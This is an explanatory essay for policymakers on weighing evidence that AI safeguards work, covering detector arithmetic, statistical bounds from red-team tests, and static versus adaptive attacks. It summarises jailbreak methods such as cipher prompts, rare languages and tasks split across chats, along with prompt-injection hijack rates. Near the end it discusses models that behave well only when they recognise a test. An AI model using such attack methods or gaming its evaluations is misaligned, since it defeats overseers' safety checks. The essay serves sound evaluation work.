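# How Policymakers Should Weigh Evidence That AI Safeguards Work

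## What it means to say that an AI safeguard works

An AI safeguard is a technical measure to prevent, block or reveal harmful use or behaviour of an AI system. For example, one safeguard distinguishes AI-generated images from photographs, and another stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent. Companies build these measures and researchers test them, but the people who decide whether to rely on them are often legislators, regulators, standards bodies, buyers and judges, who seldom run tests themselves. They instead receive a claim that the safeguard works, usually with a percentage attached.

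### The decisions that rest on such claims

A law can require a safeguard without specifying how well it must work. The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) requires companies whose generative AI systems (systems that produce text, images, video or audio) have more than a million monthly users to offer the public a free "AI detection tool" for checking whether the company's own system made or altered a picture, video or recording. Users must be able to upload a file or paste a link, and other software must be able to call on the tool, but the statute gives no figure for how often the tool has to be right. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, with penalties of $5,000 per violation per day, according to *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Morgan Lewis. About eight weeks later, the state replaced the detection tool with a "disclosure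 verification tool". *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists no required level of accuracy among the changes to the tool.

Regulators and standards bodies have to turn legal terms into something that a company can test. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output and make it detectable by means that are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable", as far as technically feasible. Independent experts spelled out those terms in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Companies that sign the code can rely on its measures to show that they comply with the Act, while those that choose another route have to convince national authorities one by one. About 190 companies and organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, according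 to the Commission's web page on the code.

Buyers, such as a school district that wants to catch AI-written essays, a bank that fears fake video calls, or a government department, also need to know whether a safeguard works. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that California now requires AI vendors seeking state contracts to address risks such as bias and harmful content. It also describes two California laws of September 2026 that set up a framework for independent verification organisations and a register of AI auditors, and an Illinois law that requires yearly outside audits of the major developers. Auditors will therefore also have to say whether a safeguard works.

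The remaining decision, whether to release a model, mostly belongs to the company that built it. Several developers have published frameworks that tie release to safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-backed survey of research by an international group of experts, tabulates a dozen of them. Amazon's, for example, rules out public deployment of a model above certain danger thresholds unless "appropriate" mitigations are in place. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, an internal Safety Advisory Group decides what is appropriate. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI's framework lists possible tests of safeguards but does not commit the company to running them. Such internal decisions also matter to regulators, who, according to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), have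 begun to treat developers' own safety tests as the main factual basis for oversight.

### Detectors, filters and safeguards inside the model

A detector sorts content or users into classes. A teacher who pastes an essay into a website and reads "probably AI-written" has used one. Some detectors look for a mark that the generating system left on purpose, such as a watermark (a faint pattern in the pixels or the choice of words) or a signed note in the file's metadata. Forensic detectors instead infer a machine origin from traces in the content itself. The European code requires detection of marks but makes forensic detection optional, because its drafters judged in June 2026 that forensic detection was not yet mature enough to meet the law's requirements. A legislator who hears that "detection works" should therefore ask which kind the speaker means. A tool may read one company's watermark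 very well and still be unable to identify a picture from a generator that leaves no mark.

A filter is a detector that automatically blocks or removes what it flags. For example, a program might screen every message to a chatbot and block those it classifies as requests for help with a biological weapon. No person reviews the decision first, so every error takes effect immediately.

Other safeguards are part of the model itself. For example, developers train a chatbot to refuse when a user asks how to build a bomb from household materials. The refusal comes from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its answers, so there is no separate component to inspect or switch on. Some companies publish these weights for download, and anyone with the skill can then train the refusal away, as Bengio and colleagues explain. That person cannot remove a filter on the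 company's own servers, but the filter does not protect the downloaded copy.

Commercial systems often combine several of these measures, which makes it hard to tell how much each one contributes. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), a study of AI assistants for biology, examined two set-ups built on a model called Opus, each with an extra control downstream of the model provider. Both set-ups distinguished dangerous requests from harmless ones well enough to count as selective. The provider's own blocking accounted for 55.3 points of that discrimination, while the downstream controls contributed −4.3 and 0.0. A buyer who saw only the overall score could not have known that the downstream control did not improve it.

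### Where the claims appear

Policymakers meet claims about safeguards in documents of many kinds:

- Sales material, meaning product pages, brochures and replies to tenders, which often gives one headline figure.
- System cards, which a developer publishes alongside a new model and which report its safety tests.
- Company safety frameworks, which set out in advance what safeguards a model needs at what level of danger.
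- Safety cases, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.
- Compliance files, such as the records of internal testing that signatories of the European code may show to the authorities.
- Preprints, research papers that their authors post online before other researchers have reviewed them.
- Conference and journal papers, which have gone through such a review.
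- Government test reports, from public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute that examine models themselves.
- Reports by third-party evaluators, organisations outside the developer that test a system or review the developer's evidence.
- Evidence reviews, which gather many studies; the *International AI Safety Report* is one.
- Press releases and news stories, which pass on results from any of the above.

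### Four meanings of "it works"

Take a bank that wants to stop criminals from impersonating its executives on video calls with AI-made faces and voices. A vendor offers a detector and says that it works. The vendor may mean any of these:

1. The detector performs well on a test set, a fixed collection of real and fake clips.
2. It performs well in use, on the bank's actual calls.
3. It withstands people who know about it and try to defeat it.
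4. It reduces harm: fewer criminals get away with money.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the next, and the reasons differ from step to step.

The videos used to test a detector differ from those it has to classify in actual use. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) describes the traces that detectors of fake video look for: telltale frequency patterns, flicker between frames, and odd blinking. Newer generators leave fewer of these traces, and video-call compression can erase the rest. A detector trained on clean clips from older generators can therefore score very well on similar clips but miss many of the fakes that reach the bank. Ho and colleagues call this a question of external validity, meaning whether a result holds outside the test conditions.

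Testing safeguards inside a model is further complicated because some models recognise a test and behave differently in it. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) concludes that if a model does something under test, the test shows that it can do it, but is much weaker evidence of how often it does so in ordinary use. In one calculation, a model passes because it shows an unwanted behaviour under test at a rate 5 percentage points below the permitted limit. Its rate in deployment is 20 points higher than in the test, which puts it 15 points over the limit.

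Good performance in ordinary use is weak evidence that a safeguard will stop attackers, because ordinary users do not search for weak spots. A filter that fails on one phrasing in ten thousand would look nearly perfect over a random day's traffic, but once somebody found that phrasing and posted it on a forum, the filter would stop none of the people who copied it. Bengio and colleagues describe a crowd-sourced effort that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. The methods they list include writing a harmful request in cipher or in a language that is rare in the training data, and splitting a dangerous task into innocent-looking pieces over several conversations. They add that many current models resist most of the known methods, but that people keep finding new ones.

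The European code usefully separates these questions. Under "reliability", companies measure error rates on unaltered content of varied length, size and subject, where possible with material not used to develop the system. Under "robustness", they test whether detection still works after everyday handling such as cropping, compression, screenshots and print-and-scan, and then after deliberate attempts to remove or forge the mark.

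When people claim that a safeguard works, the step they most often skip is showing that it reduces harm. Even if the bank's detector were perfect, it could raise the alarm after the transfer had gone through, or the employee could ignore the warning because the "chief executive" was shouting. People also sometimes stop a fraud without a detector. Ho and colleagues describe an attempt to impersonate a Ferrari executive that failed when the recipient asked a question only the real executive could have answered. They propose counting how many staged attacks fail before the victim complies, and comparing the result with that of a group that has no defence. The comparison is essential because some attacks would fail anyway. If 70 of 100 attacks fail with the tool and 60 of 100 fail without it, the tool accounts for only ten of the failures.

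In medicine, *GRADE Guidelines* (Schünemann, Mustafa and colleagues, 2019), written for panels that make medical recommendations, treats the accuracy of a diagnostic test as only a surrogate for whether patients end up better off. For AI safeguards, direct evidence of real-world outcomes is often missing. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, lists the assessment of safeguards among the field's open problems. It notes that few studies account for how offenders actually behave and move between platforms, and that companies may have little incentive to give researchers the access they would need. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on real-world effectiveness as limited for AI safeguards in general.

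In everyday English, an "effective" safeguard reduces harm, but under the European Commission code, marking and detection are effective when people can access and understand the detection result. The code sets no numerical measure for this. A company can therefore truthfully report an effective solution under the code even if nobody has checked whether it reduces the number of people deceived.

The four meanings are also not strictly ordered, so a safeguard can satisfy a more demanding one and fail a less demanding one. A filter may resist every attacker in a laboratory and still be unusable in practice because it also blocks half of the legitimate users. Explaining how that happens requires some arithmetic.

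### What a flag is worth

Four quantities matter. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a detector catches. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it wrongly flags. (Medical papers tend to give the complement, specificity: 91% specificity is a false positive rate of 9%.) The base rate is how common the thing sought is in the population where the tool is used. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are correct, and it is what the person holding a flag wants to know. It depends on the other three:

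positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)]

The top line counts the correct flags and the bottom line counts all flags.

Now an invented example. An insurer buys a tool that spots AI-made photographs of damaged cars. The tool has a sensitivity of 98% and a false positive rate of 2%. At first the insurer runs it only on claims that its staff already find suspicious, where one photograph in ten is fake. Pleased with the result, it extends the tool to all claims, where one in a hundred is fake. Finally a photo-storage service licenses the same tool to scan everything that its customers upload, where such fakes make up one picture in 100,000. This is what happens in each setting for every 10 million photographs:

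| Setting | Base rate | Fakes present | Fakes caught | Genuine photos flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious claims | 10% | 1,000,000 | 980,000 | 180,000 | about 84% |
| All claims | 1% | 100,000 | 98,000 | 198,000 | about 33% |
| All uploads | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 98 | 199,998 | about 0.05% |

The same tool classifies 98% of the photographs correctly in all three rows, so the vendor could advertise it as "98% accurate" each time. Yet a flag goes from fairly strong grounds for suspicion to almost none, because genuine photographs come to outnumber fakes so heavily that the 2% wrongly flagged far outnumber the fakes detected. In the last row, a tool that never flagged anything would be 99.999% accurate. For even half of the flags in that row to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000, some two thousand times lower than it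 is.

Ho and colleagues run a similar calculation for fraudulent calls, with a defence that stops 90% of attacks and lets 99% of legitimate calls through undisturbed. Its interventions are right 47.6% of the time if 1% of calls are attacks, 8.3% if 0.1% are, and 0.9% if 0.01% are. If the defence disturbed only one legitimate call in a thousand, its interventions would be right 47.4% of the time when 0.1% of calls are attacks. The area under the curve, a summary score that many detection papers report, would be the same at every base rate, so it doesn't show that interventions are wrong more often when attacks are rarer.

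A World Health Organization panel's decision about commercial blood tests for tuberculosis depended on the same calculation. The tests had a sensitivity of 59% and a specificity of 91%. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 have the disease, such a test finds 59, misses 41 and wrongly flags 81, so most positive results are wrong. Schünemann and colleagues also cite an estimate that replacing the usual microscope examination with blood tests in India would lead doctors to diagnose 14,000 more true cases and 121,000 more false ones. The panel recommended against the tests. A false positive meant needless drugs, stigma and perhaps a missed case of pneumonia.

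That last point explains why no single predictive value is good enough for every purpose. If a flag only prompts a phone call before a large transfer, a bank may accept ten false alarms for each fraud. If a flag cuts off a call or leads to a student being accused of cheating, ten false alarms for each correct flag is a lot. Users can also raise the predictive value. The insurer's first setting gave the best results because human suspicion had already raised the base rate, and a bank gets a similar effect if it checks only calls that involve large sums.

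The same arithmetic applies to filters and trained refusals, where a false positive is a blocked legitimate request, such as a vaccine researcher's question. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* found that its two set-ups could still distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones on new tasks. But the data could not rule out that they blocked as many as 51.8% and 40.9% of the matched legitimate requests, respectively, when the study had set a limit of 20%.

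### What a complete claim has to state

The American firm Workado advertised 98% accuracy for its detector of AI-written text. A bare percentage like this omits nearly everything that these calculations need. Ho and colleagues ask policymakers and buyers to insist that anyone claiming "99% accurate deepfake detection" state the generators, channel conditions, operating point and base rate behind the figure. For safeguards in general, six items are enough to specify a claim.

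The first is the task, which covers what the safeguard had to tell apart or prevent and which of the four meanings of "works" the evidence addresses. A claim that a tool "detects AI images" might mean that it reads one company's watermark, or that it recognises fakes from any source.

The next element is the population, meaning the people or material tested, and how common real cases were among them. Error rates measured on essays by native speakers may not hold for essays by other writers. A buyer can put a different base rate into the formula, but this does not correct error rates that were measured on the wrong material.

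Anyone who claims that a safeguard works should state whether someone tried to evade it during testing. If nobody tried, the test is still good evidence about ordinary use, as long as this is disclosed. If someone did try, the reader needs to know how skilled they were, what they knew about the safeguard, and how many attempts they had.

Evidence that a detector works has to include both the share of real cases it misses and the share of innocent cases it flags, measured at the same setting. Most detectors give each case a score and flag those that score above a threshold someone has chosen. Lowering the threshold catches more real cases but also flags more innocent ones. If a vendor quotes sensitivity (the share of real cases caught) at one threshold and the false positive rate at another, the two figures together don't describe how the tool performs at any single setting.

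Tests should cover the whole system that people will use, including the underlying model and any other filters. The biology study shows why, since in a test of the complete system, effects that came from the provider were attributed to the downstream controls.

Last, the date. Generators improve and attackers learn, so an error rate goes stale even when nobody touches the tool.

A claim about the insurer's tool that includes all six might read: "In March 2026, version 4.2, running at its default threshold inside the insurer's own app, flagged 98% of 5,000 fake damage photographs from three named generators and 2% of 20,000 genuine photographs from customers. Nobody in the test tried to fool it." From this claim, unlike "98% accurate", the storage service could have worked out before signing anything that nearly all of its flags would be wrong.

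## How much a test result proves

Once a claim is complete, a reader can use the likelihood ratio to judge how far the result should change anybody's mind. This ratio is how many times as probable the result is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. The insurer's detector flags 98% of fake photographs and 2% of genuine ones, so a flag is 49 times as probable if the photograph is fake, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 49.

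The ratio works on odds. Among the suspicious claims one photograph in ten is fake, so the odds of a fake are 1 to 9 before the tool runs. A flag multiplies them by 49, which makes 49 to 9, or about 84%, the same figure that the earlier formula gave. The general rule is

odds after the result = odds before it × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the result is not evidence either way. A ratio of 0.1 cuts the odds to a tenth of their previous value, so the result favours the rival hypothesis.

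The rule also applies to tests of a safeguard itself, where the two hypotheses are that it fails too often and that it fails acceptably rarely. A clean run, in which the safeguard never fails, is the result that most needs interpreting.

### When nothing goes wrong

Anthropic tested whether instructions hidden in web pages could take control of its model Claude Opus 5 while the model was using a browser. They never did in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. This result rules out high failure rates, and readers can calculate which ones, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero.

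Suppose a safeguard fails with probability p in each trial, and the outcome of one trial has no bearing on the next. It survives one trial with probability 1 − p and n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Now look for the failure rate at which a clean run would be a 5% fluke:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and

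p ≈ 3/n

Under the "rule of three", if a safeguard passes all n tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3/n. A safeguard with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. For the 129 browser scenarios, the bound is about 2.3%, or one in 43.

For 520 trials with no failures, the rule gives about 0.6%. The exact 95% upper bound, 1 minus the nth root of 0.05, is 0.57%, or one in 174. This sample size is common because AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a chatbot refused all of them, the result would still be consistent with it complying with up to about 5,700 of every million similar requests.

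The bound is not an estimate of the failure rate, which may be far lower or even zero. It also does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 0.57%, because that probability depends partly on how likely each possible rate was before the test.

Drug safety researchers use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial suffered, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes it as a regulatory requirement. When a study reports "zero events", *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they followed for how long. Thoroughness matters just as much in AI testing. If the program that scores a chatbot's answers overlooks harmful ones, the test will record no failures even though the chatbot is unsafe.

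### What a clean run does to belief

A regulator can use an upper bound to see which failure rates a test makes implausible, but may also want to know how much more confident to be that the safeguard is good enough. Bandana Kaur works this out for developers' safety tests in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

Kaur compares an elevated failure rate, p₁, with an acceptable one, p₀. In most of the examples p₀ is half of p₁, since a 50% reduction is what safety reports most often claim. The chance of a clean run under each hypothesis is the one derived above, so the likelihood ratio of a clean run is

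(1 − p₁)ⁿ ÷ (1 − p₀)ⁿ

A model that fails on 0.1% of prompts has a 59.4% chance (0.999⁵²⁰) of refusing all 520 prompts in a test. A model that fails on 0.05% has a 77.1% chance (0.9995⁵²⁰). Someone who thought the two failure rates equally likely before the test would still give the higher one a probability of 44% after 520 refusals.

If the two possible failure rates are 1% and 0.5%, the same 520 refusals have a likelihood ratio of 0.07, and the undecided person's probability for the higher rate falls from 50% to 7%. The result differs because the expected number of failures is larger. A model that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times in 520 trials, so a run with no failures would be surprising. The expected number is only about half a failure at 0.1% and a quarter at 0.05%, so a run with no failures would be unsurprising at either rate.

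The formula can also be turned round to give the number of trials required. Suppose a clean run has to multiply the odds of the elevated rate by some factor τ or less, with τ = 0.1 for a tenfold reduction. Setting the likelihood ratio at or below τ and taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln τ ÷ ln[(1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₀)] ≈ −ln τ ÷ (p₁ − p₀)

The approximation again replaces ln(1 − p) with −p. For a tenfold reduction when comparing rates of 1% and 0.5%, it gives 2.303 ÷ 0.005, or about 461 prompts. The exact formula gives 458.

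A regulator might ask for less, requiring only that a model with a 1% failure rate have less than a 5% chance of passing. The chance of that model producing no failures in n prompts, 0.99ⁿ, then has to be below 0.05, which takes 299 prompts. This is the rule of three solved for the number of prompts. This standard needs fewer prompts because it in effect compares a 1% failure rate with a rate of zero, and those are easier to tell apart than 1% and 0.5%. A developer who says 299 prompts are enough should therefore state which standard the test is meant to meet.

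Kaur gives these numbers of clean, independent trials, where the acceptable rate in the last three rows is half the elevated one:

| What the clean run has to achieve | Rate of 1% | Rate of 0.1% | Rate of 0.01% | Rate of 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model with this rate passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds of the elevated rate halve | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
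| They fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| They fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Showing that a failure rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many trials. Seven of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined have at least the 299 prompts required for the first cell of the table. The largest has 2,100, too few for the next cell.

Showing that one version of a model outperforms another is harder, because chance affects both results. If an update cut the true failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, a comparison with 520 prompts per version would detect the improvement only about 23% of the time. Kaur calculates that a developer would need about 3,700 prompts per version for an 80% chance of detecting it.

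### Where larger tests stop helping

Every tester has a budget. If N is the largest number of independent trials that anyone can afford, and r is the acceptable rate divided by the elevated one, then solving the sample-size formula for the failure rate gives

lowest rate that a clean run can address ≈ −ln τ ÷ [N × (1 − r)]

With 100,000 trials and r at one half, this comes to about 0.0014%, or one failure in 72,000. If the failure rate is lower than that, no failure-free run within the budget can even halve the odds, however varied the prompts. Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that a single result can change belief within a given budget. Rescoring or regrouping the same answers afterwards cannot raise the ceiling, because it adds no information about the model.

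The 100,000 figure is an assumption, and a company that can generate and score ten million prompts by machine would lower the boundary a hundredfold. Its scoring program would then have to recognise a failure that might occur once in a million answers, and whether the program can do this is hard to check in advance. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger lies below the boundary. Nobody has good measurements of how often models would give real help with, say, a biological weapon. But if that rate is below the boundary, regulators gain nothing by demanding a longer list of prompts and need evidence of another kind.

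A single failure can tell more than a clean run, or less. The chance of exactly one failure in n trials is n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, so the likelihood ratio of that result is

(p₁ ÷ p₀) × [(1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₀)]ⁿ⁻¹

One failure in 520 trials is 1.54 times as likely if the true failure rate is 0.1% as it is if the rate is 0.05%. This is somewhat stronger evidence than a run with no failures, for which the ratio is 0.77. If the two rates are instead 1% and 0.5%, the ratio for one failure is 0.15, so the result favours the lower rate, because a model that fails 1% of the time should have failed about five times.

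This comparison concerns only how often the model fails. Thousands of refusals don't show that the model can never produce a working recipe for a nerve agent, but a single answer containing one would come close to showing that it can, provided testers can reproduce the answer.

### Representative inputs and independent trials

These calculations assume that the test inputs resemble those the safeguard will receive in use and that each trial is independent of the others, but either assumption may be wrong.

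Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, resisted all 200 attempts to hijack it in a restricted coding environment, VentureBeat reported. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the attack success rate in that environment is 1.5%. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface without additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The 1.5% bound, though sound for the coding environment, did not apply to the graphical interface. A test with no failures bounds the failure rate only for the kind of input tested, and applying that bound to another kind requires a separate argument that the two are alike.

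Kaur measured how similar the prompts are in AdvBench and HarmBench, two public sets of harmful requests. By two measures, the prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 questions that real users had asked chatbots. This shows that the benchmarks do not represent ordinary traffic, though their designers never meant them to. It matters more whether they represent real attacks, but there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

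The Opus 4.6 results also suggest that repeated attempts were not independent. Attackers had succeeded 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt, but they would have passed that rate by the eighth if each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success. Some targets were probably breached quickly while others resisted attack almost indefinitely. Repeated attempts on the same target therefore provide less evidence about other targets than the same number of independent attempts would.

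Ordinary test sets have a similar problem. Their designers often write a few templates and reword each one many times, and a model that refuses one wording will probably refuse its siblings. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between answers within it. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. The 520 prompts are then worth about 274 independent ones, which is fewer than the 299 needed to give a model with a 1% failure rate less than a 5% chance of passing. The correction is only approximate, but clustering always makes a clean run more likely for a given failure rate, and so less informative.

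Asking each prompt only once can also hide differences in how often models fail. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, gave models the same prompts up to 100 times each. Models that looked alike after three or fewer answers had quite different failure rates when tested more, and the rates also varied considerably between prompts. A thorough test needs many different prompts and several answers to each, and its report has to state the two numbers separately.

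Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts. Testers had sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card reported results by prompt, not by answer. As Kaur points out, readers therefore can't calculate how often an individual answer was harmful, even though users receive individual answers.

### What a failure rate measures

A model's measured failure rate depends on the tester, the scoring rule and the budget as well as the model. Changing any of the first three changes the rate even if the model stays the same, so the rate is not a fixed property of the model.

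The number of tries an attack is allowed has the simplest effect on its success rate. If an attack has a 1% chance of working, the chance that it works at least once in 392 independent tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and identifies a published study that made a similar comparison. The study reported an 89% success rate for a new attack and 31% for an older one, but the new attack had 392 tries at each request and the older one had only one.

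Attackers' budgets also explain some of the contradictory figures. Bengio and colleagues reported that skilled attackers who get ten tries bypass safeguards about half the time. The Decoder reported that in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Newer models probably are much harder to attack, but the two tests also used different attackers and tasks, so the gap between their results doesn't measure the improvement.

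Changing the kind of attack can matter as much as changing the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks generated by an automated tester, but on 3.77% of indirect ones, which hide in emails, web pages and other material the model processes. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that neither figure is the probability of a breach in actual use. Even a setting that controls how random the model's wording is has some effect. In Broadwater's first experiment, the failure rate rose from about 5.5% at the lowest setting to 7.6% at the highest.

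A model's failure rate depends on how the scoring rule defines failure. Chouldechova and colleagues found a request for tips on using adult dating apps in a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests. They also reviewed ten requests about political activities and judged that answering would clearly break the provider's policy in only one case. A model that answers such questions gets a high failure rate even though its answers are acceptable.

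Scoring errors can also create a difference between two equally safe systems. Most large tests use a program to judge the answers, and the program has a sensitivity and a false positive rate like any other detector:

reported failure rate = sensitivity × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose two AI systems each give harmful answers half the time, and a program checks their answers for harm. For the first system, the program recognises 76% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones. For the second, it recognises 90% and wrongly flags 30%. The program is right 80% of the time for both systems, yet it reports a failure rate of 46% for the first and 60% for the second. A buyer comparing these rates would conclude that the first system is safer, although the difference comes entirely from the program's mistakes.

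It remains to ask what the tester's own record adds. Kaur considers the chance q₁ that a given team breaks an unsafe system and the chance q₀ that the same team breaks an acceptable one. If the team tries and fails, the likelihood ratio is

(1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀)

In a hypothetical example, one team breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a system, that is strong evidence the system is acceptable, because such a failure is only one ninth as likely with an unsafe system (0.1 ÷ 0.9). A test using a fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean trials to provide equally strong evidence, if unsafe systems failed 0.1% of trials and acceptable ones 0.05%. A second team also breaks 90% of unsafe systems, but it breaks 85% of acceptable ones, perhaps because it counts trivial lapses as breaks. Its failure to break a system is weaker evidence, since that is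 two thirds as likely with an unsafe system as with an acceptable one, and its success is almost no evidence that a system is unsafe. Both teams have the same success rate against unsafe systems, so that rate alone is a poor guide to how much their results prove.

A developer can estimate q₁ by having the team attack a model with a known flaw. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish how often their testers find the flaw. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a system that everyone agrees is acceptable. For both estimates, a hundred messages from one expert, each shaped by the reply to the last, count as one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different person who knows nothing of the first attempt.

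### Static and adaptive tests

A static test uses a fixed set of inputs prepared without regard to the safeguard being tested. In an adaptive test, the tester adjusts to the safeguard, as a real adversary would. Static tests are cheap and repeatable, and they are useful for checking how a safeguard handles ordinary use or whether an update has broken something. They are weaker evidence about attackers, because the rule of three applies only if future inputs come from the same source as the test inputs, and an attacker looks for inputs that the testers missed.

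A static test can greatly understate a weakness. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with tools such as email. The strongest attack in an existing test set hijacked the agent 11% of the time. Red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, then developed new attacks for that model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks not used in development, according to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The model dates from October 2024, so the figures don't show how vulnerable current agents are.

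Published defences have also failed. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) defeated twelve of them, including peer-reviewed ones, although the original papers had reported almost no failures for most of the twelve.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) reports a smaller gap. The researchers took the worst result for each of several defences on a small model and averaged them, which gave a failure rate of 21.7% in static tests and 41.8% in adaptive ones. The gap was 11.5 percentage points on a second model and averaged 15.8 points across the two. Part of this gap may come from the choice of cases. The static tests covered 420 cases, while the adaptive tests, which are expensive to run, covered 40 that the researchers selected because the unprotected model was already vulnerable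 in them. The direction of the result agrees with the other evidence, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

A defence can pass adaptive tests. He and colleagues also built their own defence, and each of the six adaptive attacks they tried on it succeeded less than 10% of the time. This result is far more informative than a perfect score on a static list of attacks, but it still depends on the six attacks used. Nasr and colleagues point out that a test can never prove a defence robust and can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

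Whether adaptive methods can get round Kaur's boundary for very rare failures is an open question, which *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) partly answers. Plain sampling of a well-trained model usually turns up no harmful output, so the only lower limit it can give for the harm rate is zero. The paper's method raises that limit with the same rigour by steering the model towards harmful outputs and keeping track of how probable they were. This can expose a dangerous model sooner, but a regulator needs an upper limit on the harm rate to certify a model as safe.

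### Is the adaptive attacker realistic?

Few criminals have a research team's skill, computers or knowledge of how a safeguard works. A safeguard that only such a team can break may stop nearly everyone else, and a regulator who rejected it because the team broke it would give up real protection.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately give their attackers large computing resources to find out whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. Security researchers have long assumed that the adversary knows the design. On this view, a defence is not secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can overcome it in 24 hours. That standard is reasonable for researchers, but a policymaker may care a great deal about how much effort an attack takes, since needing a day's work on a cluster will deter most people who want to cheat in an exam.

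The objection is much weaker where one successful attack is enough. Once an attack is published, others can copy it without the skill needed to create it. Attackers may not need detailed knowledge of their target either, since the attacks that red-teamers wrote for one of CAISI's simulated workplaces also worked in the other three. Skilled attacks are becoming easier to produce, now that OpenAI has trained a model to carry out attacks in its own tests. And testers can recruit realistic adversaries instead of imagining them. CAISI helped analyse a public competition in which people tried to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and it regards such contests as a better guide to real-world attacks.

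A safeguard should be tested against the kind of attacker the policymaker is worried about. A filter against casual abuse should be tested mainly against people with modest resources who make a few tries, and its failure rate against a well-funded laboratory matters less. With biological weapons, the threat comes from a handful of determined people, so the test should use determined attackers. Developers can inform both kinds of decision by reporting how the failure rate rises with the attacker's effort. When CAISI repeated five kinds of hijacking attack 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Anyone who knows how many tries their own system would allow can tell which figure is closer to their case.

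### When a model recognises the test

All of this assumes that the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. A model that recognises a test may behave better as a result, or worse if it infers that actions in a simulation have no consequences. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) warns of errors in both directions.

An unsafe model can produce a clean run by behaving well whenever it detects a test. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an unsafe model does this throughout. An unsafe model then has at least a 10% chance of a clean run, so the likelihood ratio for a clean run (unsafe to safe) cannot fall below 0.1. A million more prompts would not lower this limit, because the model would behave well on those too.

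It is unclear how often models behave differently because they recognise a test. Research summarised in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) finds that models tend to behave more safely when they remark that they are being tested, but that the effect of test awareness varies in size and direction between models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which such remarks made little difference. Some of the disagreement may come from treating several abilities as one. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured. In at least one case, an outside evaluator declined to judge a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise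 the test.

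## What the source of a result tells you

Rigour is the care with which researchers designed, ran and reported a study. The venue where a result appeared is a clue to its rigour only if somebody there checks the work, and what they check varies a great deal. Policymakers who cannot rerun a test often confuse venue with rigour, so they feel safer citing a journal article than a preprint, and a preprint than a blog post.

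### What each venue checks

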